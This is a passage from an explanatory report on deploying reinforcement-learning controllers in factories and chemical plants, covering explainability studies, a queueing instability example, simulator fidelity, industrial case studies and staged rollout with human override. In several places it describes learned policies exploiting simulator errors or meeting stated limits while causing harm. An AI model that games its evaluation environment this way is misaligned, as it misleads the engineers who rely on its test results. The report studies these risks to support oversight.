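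All these tasks involve predictions, which do not affect the next case the way a dispatcher's choices do. Helping someone judge a single case well therefore does not show that they can judge a policy.

### Guessing an agent's next move

Researchers have asked people to predict a policy's behaviour in several experiments, mostly in games and other small simulated worlds. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants predicted an agent's choice at a series of decision points and saw the explanation only after each prediction. Their accuracy varied from one point to the next and did not improve with practice, even though they had seen explanations of the agent's earlier choices.

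Later results are better. In *RACCER* (2023), users studied ten states with counterfactual explanations and then predicted the agent's action in ten test states without any. Users shown counterfactuals designed for reinforcement learning predicted more accurately than users shown an older kind. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. With the paper's explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high as with two simpler kinds of explanation or with none. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and those written by human experts.

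These experiments provide evidence that an explanation can show people what a policy usually does. But they score people on predicting the next action, and someone can score well while mispredicting the decisions that matter most. A decision tree copied from a network can have high fidelity and the same flaw. For example, someone who always predicts the usual action may be right in 98 of 100 states and miss the two harmful ones.

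*xSRL* (2024) deals with danger more directly, by explaining both how an agent pursues its task and how risky it estimates an action to be. These explanations are approximations too. Among agents with an added safety policy, even the closest match to an agent's risk estimates had a typical error of 33% on a normalised scale. The risk estimates are also the agent's own, so even a perfect explanation would not reveal a danger the agent had failed to learn.

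### A readable rule that makes queues grow for ever

Readable policies avoid unfaithful explanations because people read the rule that the plant uses. However, a person can correctly predict every choice a rule makes and still be wrong about how the plant will behave. Lu and Kumar described the standard example in 1991.

A line has two stations, A and B. One job arrives every hour and goes through four steps:

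| Step | Station | Hours per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 |
| 2 | B | 0.6 |
| 3 | B | 0.1 |
| 4 | A | 0.6 |

Each station has 0.7 hours of work per job, so it should be busy only 70% of the time. The policy has two short rules, and neither looks dangerous. Station A gives step 4 priority over step 1, so nearly finished jobs leave sooner. Station B gives step 2 priority over step 3.

Now suppose a disruption has left 100 jobs waiting for step 1 and the rest of the line empty. The numbers below are rounded.

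| Period | Station A | Station B | Jobs waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–11 | Clears the backlog at step 1 | Works on step 2 | 93 for step 2, 18 for step 3 |
| Hours 11–150 | Does step 1 on new arrivals, otherwise idle | Works on step 2 | 250 for step 3 |
| Hours 150–175 | Works on step 4 | Works on step 3 | 208 for step 4, 25 for step 1 |
| Hours 175–300 | Works on step 4 | Idle | 150 for step 1 |

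In the first period, A finishes step 1 on ten jobs an hour, far more than B can handle. B always has a job waiting for step 2, so it never starts step 3, and no jobs reach step 4. In the second period, A has almost nothing to do because everything it could work on is stuck at B. After 150 hours, B has completed step 2 on all 250 jobs, the original 100 and the 150 that have arrived since.

B then finishes step 3 for the 250 jobs in 25 hours, and they pile up at A for step 4. Because step 4 has priority, A starts no new arrivals for 150 hours, and B soon runs out of work. When A has finished, 150 new jobs are waiting for step 1 and the rest of the line is empty again. The cycle then repeats, starting with a backlog 50% larger than last time. The backlog reaches 225 jobs after another 450 hours and about 340 after a further 675.

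Each station was idle for 125 of the first 300 hours while work for it was stuck at the other. This happened because steps 2 and 4 hardly ever run at the same time. While B works on step 2, it sends A no jobs for step 4, and while A works on step 4, it sends B no jobs for step 2. The two steps therefore take turns, as if they shared one machine, which would have to do 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 hours of work every hour. *A Numerical Approach to Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks* (2016) states that, with these priorities and one arrival an hour, the queues stay under control if and only if each station has spare capacity and steps 2 and 4 together take less than an hour. *A Hierarchical Approach to Robust Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks* (2023) also identifies priority for steps 4 and 2 as the problem case.

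A perfectly faithful attribution for any single decision on this line would show that A chose a job because the job was ready for step 4, and an expert would probably approve. It would not reveal the growing backlog, which results from how the two stations affect each other over hundreds of hours. There is also no general method for predicting such backlogs from the rules. *On deciding stability of multiclass queueing networks under buffer priority scheduling policies* (2007) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every network with fixed priorities and fixed processing times, whether its queues stay bounded.

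A simulation of a month or two would reveal the problem on this line, so the example favours testing. But a readable policy is much easier to repair. Once engineers have seen the queues swing, they can trace the cause to two priorities and change one of them. If B does step 3 before step 2, finished jobs reach A steadily and both stations work at once. The line then completes about 1.4 jobs an hour and clears the original 100 in roughly ten days. With a neural network, engineers would see the same swings but have no rule to change.

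### An experiment that would settle the question

The most informative experiment would give planners and engineers a set of policies that all perform well under ordinary conditions, some sound and some with a known fault, such as neglecting a rare product or causing a deadlock after an unusual breakdown. One group would get a network and a simulator, a second would get the same plus explanations, and a third would get a readable policy with similar performance and the same fault. Every group would have the same number of hours, then predict whether each policy would fail under conditions they could not simulate, and how. The researchers would then run those conditions and count false alarms as well as correct warnings, because someone who expects every policy to fail would never miss a failure.

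If explanations raised the share of faults that people foresee from 50% to 70%, about 90 judgements of faulty policies per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if each participant made several. Such a result, without a matching rise in false alarms, would show that explanations help more than the same hours of simulation. If the second group did no better than the first, plants would have little reason to rely on explanations for foreseeing failures, however faithful they are. If the third group did clearly better than the other two, that would mean people need a policy they can read, and a plant could then weigh that benefit against the output it would lose by giving up the network.

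## Do stated limits and simulated tests hold in a running plant?

A limit protects a plant only from harms that someone has defined in measurable terms, and a simulated test is useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the plant. There is little published evidence from running plants on dispatching. The evidence is better for process control, where a learned controller has run part of a chemical plant for more than four years.

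### Harms that are hard to write as limits

Some undesired behaviours are much easier to turn into limits than others.

| Harm | What a limit could measure | What the limit would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Excess pressure | The pressure itself | Little, if the sensor works |
| Deadlock | Which job holds which machine | Breakdowns and routes absent from the plant model |
| A neglected customer | How late each order is | Orders that are always just inside the limit |
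| Slow wear | Load, starts, running hours | Damage that these figures do not predict |
| A schedule that staff cannot follow | Changeovers per shift, people available | Skills, fatigue and habits that nobody has recorded |

Pressure is the easiest to limit because a gauge measures the harm directly. Deadlock is harder, but it is a definite condition that a shield can detect and prevent.

Neglect is harder to define as a limit. If a plant forbids any order to be more than five days late, a policy can still deliver every order from one small customer four days late for a year without breaking the rule. The plant could also limit each customer's average lateness to two days, but an average over three orders a year means little, and 200 customers would need 200 such limits. After a long breakdown, there may be no schedule that satisfies them all, so somebody still has to decide which customers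 wait.

Most machines have no gauge for wear, so a limit on wear has to rely on an estimate. For ball bearings, engineers commonly assume that life is proportional to 1/load³. If a policy sends the heavy jobs to the fastest machine and raises its load by 20%, the expected life of its bearings falls to 1/1.2³, or 58%, of what it was, which would cut five years to just under three. A simulated week is too short to show that failure. Engineers could use the formula to set a weekly wear limit for each machine, but the lives of individual bearings vary widely, and many kinds of damage have no such formula.

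Defining a schedule that staff can follow is harder still. Engineers can easily specify that only two people are available for changeovers, but they are less likely to know that one of the two has never set up the older press alone, or that six changeovers in the last hour of a night shift lead to mistakes. Mayerhoff and Schmidt want future systems to account for operators' skills, fatigue and shift patterns. If workers can't follow a schedule, the plant is no longer running the policy that engineers tested.

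Designers rarely include such harms in the training reward. In the studies that Mayerhoff and Schmidt reviewed, total production time appears in 92 reward designs and lateness in 49. Machine utilisation, the most common measure of process cost, appears in 19. None of the studies used a reward learned from people's reactions, such as planners' choices between two schedules. That method might capture objections that planners can't put into numbers, but planners would not notice wear that takes three years to appear.

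A network cannot ease the load on a worn machine if it receives no information about the machine's condition, even if its training included a limit on wear. In *Reinforcement Learning in Production Planning and Control*, Farwick and Schwede (2025) compared 20 studies of order release and scheduling and found little theory to guide designers in choosing inputs. The number of inputs ranged from four to 210.

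The clearest documented case of a learned controller causing harm while respecting its stated limits comes from a simulator. On the simulated appliance line, networks with lots of ten caused deadlocks even though the action mask had permitted every lot. The published accounts of running plants describe no such case, but suppliers and their customers wrote most of those accounts, so this is weak evidence that none has occurred.

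### How far the studies got

Research on production control may show whether simulated results carry over to a running plant. Mayerhoff and Schmidt searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2024, read 249 in full and kept 166. They found another 30 by following citations, and sorted all 196 by how close each came to a working factory. The study counts below are calculated from their rounded percentages.

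| Where the policy ran | Share of studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with synthetic data | 87% | about 170 |
| Simulator with real industrial data | 10% | about 20 |
| Simulator and physical test bed | 3% | about 6 |
| Live plant, under sustained autonomous control | 0% | 0 |

The real data in the second group included production records, electricity prices and order histories. In the third group, researchers connected trained policies to industrial controllers, vehicles or robots, and some used action masks to rule out infeasible commands. Each team built its own interfaces and safety layers, so other plants can't easily reuse the work.

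Mayerhoff and Schmidt conclude that the training environment, more than the learning algorithm, now holds the field back. Most simulators leave out noise, delays and missing data, so a good result may only show that the policy suits the simulator. For instance, a job in a simulator counts as finished the moment the machine stops, but a worker in a plant may scan ten finished jobs together at the end of the hour. Until then, the network receives data that lists all ten as still in progress. Different systems in the same plant may also define "finished" differently.

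Adding such details makes the simulator slower and harder to maintain. The appliance network needed roughly 800,000 decisions to learn its task. Each training run would take 13 minutes if the simulator spent a thousandth of a second on each decision, and 22 hours if it spent a tenth of a second. Mayerhoff and Schmidt therefore want software that builds simulators from production data and recalibrates them as the plant changes. They add that limited access to data and companies' reluctance to share it are as much of an obstacle as the technical work.

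Their diagnosis is plausible, but they infer it from the stage at which studies stop, and nobody has tested it by improving a simulator while keeping the algorithm the same. Researchers may also stay in simulators because journals accept simulated results, or because a gain of a few per cent over well-tuned rules does not justify the trouble of a plant trial.

### A simulator can be accurate and still mislead

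Engineers usually check a simulator by comparing its output with past production. *Optimization of Display Production Scheduling with Reinforcement Learning*, a conference poster, reports a simulator that was 92% accurate against actual production at a display maker. The 8% error is larger than the gains of at most 4% that Stöckermann and colleagues found in their chip plant, but the comparison between the old rule and the new policy is still right if the simulator overestimates the output of both equally.

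Simulator errors are more dangerous when they affect something that only the new policy does often. Suppose a changeover takes six minutes in the simulator and ten in reality. The old rule makes ten changeovers a day, so the simulator is wrong by 40 minutes a day, or less than 3%, and passes the check. The learned policy makes 30 changeovers a day because this saves 180 minutes of waiting further down the line. The 20 extra changeovers take 120 minutes in the simulator, so the policy appears to gain an hour a day. In the plant they take 200 minutes, so it actually loses 20 minutes a day.

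Training makes such errors more likely to matter because the learner searches for whatever scores well, including cheap changeovers. Past production data give little warning because they contain only situations that arose under the old rule.

Few publications report results for the same controller in both a simulator and a physical system. In one that does, on the shaft plant of Panzer and colleagues, the networks had a 26% advantage in lateness over "first in, first out" in simulation, but this disappeared on the physical test bed. The physical run was short, so chance or a different mix of orders may explain part of the change.

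### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best evidence from a running plant comes from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems. Its learned controller operates a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR and is now part of ENEOS Materials. Conventional controllers had never been able to run this part of the process, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, and changes in the weather kept disturbing this balance.

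Yokogawa (2022) reports that the learned controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. All of the product met the required standards. After a scheduled shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, through temperature differences of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. Maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than when people adjusted the valves by hand. The comparison is with manual control because no automatic controller had done the job before.

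Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura said the reinforcement learning system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored this coverage, and no independent evaluation of the installation appears to be public.

The length of the trial matters for rare failures. By the 3/n rule, 840 hours without a failure is still compatible with one failure every 12 days. Four years without a failure, at most about 35,000 hours of operation, would lower the bound to one every 16 months. That is a good record for a column with separate safety systems, but far from enough to do without them.

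The controller also changed during those years. The 2023 announcement presents the model as robust because the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an improved version went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The old model may well have been able to continue, but its successor produced most of the year-long record.

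This controller is probably not a deep network. Its algorithm is called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), and kernel methods typically estimate the value of an action by comparing the present situation with examples:

Q(x) = w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + …

Here x is the present situation together with a possible action, x₁ and x₂ are examples, k measures similarity and the weights w come from training. Engineers can in principle look up which examples influenced a decision, though with thousands of examples this may not help them much. Yokogawa lists explainable operation and a small number of learning trials among the method's advantages. Conventional safeguards do not depend on the type of model, so Yokkaichi is good evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can run a real process behind them. It is weaker evidence about how a deep network would behave in unfamiliar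 conditions.

Yokkaichi is also a mild example of a system worrying staff while meeting every stated limit. During the 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, and the product stayed within specification. Plant staff later told Yokogawa that people could learn from these unusual moves. An operator's objection is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may be mistaken.

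In a later, larger installation, several FKDPP controllers jointly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% less use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way when it announced these results in October 2025.

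These successes are consistent with Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review, whose search terms concerned production and manufacturing planning and control and would rarely find a paper on a distillation column. They also fit the review's advice to begin with narrow tasks in which frequent disturbances call for quick corrections. The Yokkaichi controller adjusts two valves, and instruments measure the main things that can go wrong, whereas a dispatcher in a chip plant chooses among hundreds of jobs and some of its worst mistakes are not detected by any instrument.

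### Chip plants and a laptop factory

In chip plants, learned systems have begun to influence live dispatching. Sood, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that the software company minds.ai developed for the chipmaker Micron. When a machine becomes free, a conventional rule gives each waiting job a score,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

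where the factors f describe the job and the weights w determine how much each factor counts. The job with the highest score goes next. Engineers used to set the weights by hand, which is impractical for hundreds of machines whose queues keep changing. The learned agents now adjust the weights for each machine, and the rule still picks the job. The developers trained them on almost two months of real scheduling data and kept the last two weeks for evaluation.

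Sood and colleagues report that the machines limiting the plants' output processed more wafers, with "virtually no downsides". However, their chart shows zero for any shift in which the agents brought no improvement or made matters worse, with the plant's default weights as the fallback. If the agents gained 4% in one shift and lost 4% in the next, the chart would show 4% and 0%, an average gain of 2%, when the actual average was zero. They also do not state whether the agents are neural networks. The paper does show that a chipmaker let learned agents run without approval for each shift, which goes further than anything in Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review. That review excluded papers with too little detail on implementation, and may have excluded this one because it is so short.

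Two other recent papers on chip plants report no results from a live plant. *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) explains how the equipment maker Applied Materials prepares learned schedulers for customers. Yeganeh and colleagues tested their scheduler only in a simulator.

Lenovo has used a deep network to schedule the 43 assembly lines at its largest laptop factory. According to *Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the backlog of orders fell by 20%, the share of orders fulfilled improved by 23%, and scheduling took 30 minutes instead of six hours. The paper also attributes additional revenue of $1.91 billion in 2019 and $2.69 billion in 2020 to the system. Demand for laptops rose sharply in 2020, so it is hard to tell how much of the second figure came from better schedules.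 The network replaced manual scheduling, which is easier to outperform than a modern solver. People can also inspect the network's schedule before the lines follow it, so this case provides little evidence about networks that choose the next job in real time.

### Introducing a learned controller in stages

Plants can find out how a controller behaves without immediately giving it full control. Mayerhoff and Schmidt recommend four stages: advice based on simulation, shadow mode, supervised operation in which people can override the controller, and limited autonomy for a well-defined task. They want plants to agree in advance on the evidence required to move from one stage to the next.

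In shadow mode, the new controller receives live data and makes decisions, but the old one still runs the plant. Engineers can check whether data arrive on time, whether the new controller copes with missing readings and whether its choices look sensible. Engineers at Yokkaichi compared the controller's choices with past and live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with those choices. But shadow mode can't reveal the consequences of the new controller's choices. If the old controller keeps a queue at about five jobs, engineers never see how the new one handles the queue of 50 that its own decisions might have produced.

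The next stage at Yokkaichi lasted six months. Operators reviewed each recommendation and, if they agreed, entered the valve settings themselves. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they could have entered about 17,500 rounds of settings. The controller's choices now affected the process, but a person could still reject any of them. Micron's engineers similarly decided at each shift whether to follow the agents' recommendations.

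A plant that alternates between the old and new controllers can also measure the new one's benefit. If output typically varies by 5% from shift to shift, detecting a 2% improvement takes about 100 shifts with each controller, or a little over three months at two shifts a day. But switching every shift can distort the result. If the new controller dispatches all the quick jobs and leaves the slow ones for the next shift, it will look better than it is and the old controller will look worse. Alternating weekly would reduce this effect but make the trial longer.

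Limiting a controller's autonomy can mean restricting it to a narrow range of settings, a few machines or certain hours. At Yokkaichi, fixed rules limited what the controller could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off at any time. According to Control Global, Sakura's principle was that the model should never be the only safety barrier.

A trial on part of a plant can still miss problems that arise only when the controller runs all of it. On the two-station line whose queues grew for ever, the queues would have stayed under control if either station had kept its old, opposite priority. Engineers who tried each new priority separately might therefore have seen no problem and approved both.

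Once the controller is running the plant, engineers have to watch for drift. They can record how often inputs fall outside the range covered in training, and compare the simulator's forecast for each day with what happened. A widening gap suggests that the plant has changed or that the simulator was wrong from the start. Some changes require retraining straight away. Cho, Jeong and colleagues (2025) note in *Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Photolithography Scheduling* that an earlier network for display production had to be retrained whenever there was a change in the product types or in the number of masks, the stencils that carry the circuit patterns. Their own network, trained on problems with five machines and 20 masks, handled up to 20 machines and 160 masks, but only in synthetic tests.

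In the system that Sood and colleagues describe, software triggers retraining, evaluates the result and distributes the update to every plant that uses the agent. This keeps the agents up to date with little work for the engineers, but after the first update the plant no longer runs the policy its staff observed in shadow mode. A cautious plant would run each new version in shadow mode, at least briefly, and keep the previous one ready. The Yokkaichi staff planned to return to their current model if its replacement did not work.

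Finally, a plant needs to be able to withdraw the controller. It should decide beforehand which events lead to withdrawal, such as two breaches in a week or a forecast error above 10%, and who may order it, so that an operator at night does not have to phone for permission. Operators also need to be able to return to the old method, which at Yokkaichi means adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, and with experienced staff retiring, fewer operators will have practised this. The plant could keep them in practice by switching the controller off for a few planned shifts each year.
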